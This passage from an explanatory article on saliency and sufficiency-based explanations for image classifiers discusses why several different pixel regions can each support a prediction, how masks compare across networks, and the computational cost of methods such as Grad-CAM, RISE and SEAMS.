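These searches often find more than one answer. Even the two-channel example has several. Suppose a set of cells is sufficient if it produces at least 75% of the full score, which is 6.75. No single cell is enough, but three different pairs are:

- top left and bottom left, with a score of 8
- top left and top right, with a score of 7
- top right and bottom left, with a score of 7

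No cell belongs to all three pairs. Thresholding the true contributions would return only the first pair, without showing that the other two exist.

The same thing happens in photographs. In a picture of a basket of strawberries, SEAMS typically selects one or a few of them, because those are enough for the network's prediction, while a sensitivity map highlights every strawberry. Trędowicz and colleagues present this as a consequence of what they asked for rather than a fault, which seems right. But a viewer who isn't told this could easily conclude that the network did not detect the other strawberries.

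The researchers also compared masks for two networks, a small transformer and the convolutional network ConvNeXt-Tiny. These masks hardly overlapped, with an average IoU of 0.127, whereas masks from repeated searches on the same network had an IoU of about 0.6. Yet when they showed the transformer only the top 10% of pixels chosen for ConvNeXt, it gave the right class a probability of 60.3%, slightly more than the 58.8% it gave with the pixels chosen for it. Very different regions can therefore support the same network's prediction about equally well. Scattered random pixels reached 51.6% in this test, which makes the evidence a little weaker.

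If there is no unique region that carries a prediction, no value of the threshold τ can identify one. Thresholding can still find a region that carries the prediction, and it is easy to check whether a chosen region does.

### What the searches cost

The table compares the computation needed for one image. The figures for the greedy and beam searches assume a 7 × 7 grid and one forward pass per candidate set.

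| Method | Passes through the network |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | one forward, one partial backward |
| B-cos map | one forward, one backward |
| CAAP | one forward, plus one with an extra class token for every patch |
| Greedy search that ranks all 49 patches | up to 1,225 forward |
| Beam search with 5 sets of up to 10 patches | up to about 2,000 forward |
| RISE, as used on the wafers | 4,000 forward |
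| SEAMS, in its main comparison | 6,000 forward and backward |

RISE runs the network on thousands of randomly masked copies of the image and scores each pixel by the average class probability over the masks that leave it visible. On the wafers it had by far the best deletion scores, between 0.091 and 0.130 for all four networks. Its masks set pixels to zero, as the test did, which should have helped. On the product photographs it did worse than Grad-CAM on all three networks for which Jia and colleagues used Grad-CAM, scoring 0.886 against Grad-CAM's 0.413 on the ResNet.

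SEAMS took 49.4 seconds per image on a desktop graphics card, compared with 1.2 seconds for integrated gradients. A shorter search took 4.9 seconds, and its regions did better than the longer search's when only the top 10% of pixels remained (79.6% against 73.1% on the first 100 images). The researchers explain that a longer search makes the mask sparser, so it ranks fewer pixels.

Checking a region takes much less computation than searching for one. After a map and a threshold have selected a region, one forward pass with only that region tests whether it is sufficient, and one without it tests whether it is necessary. Another option is to add patches in the map's order until the network's output reaches 90% of its original value, which takes at most 49 passes on a 7 × 7 grid. In the two-channel example, this rule stops after three cells if the true contributions set the order. With Grad-CAM's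 order, the score goes from 4 to 2 to 6 to 9, so the rule keeps the whole image.
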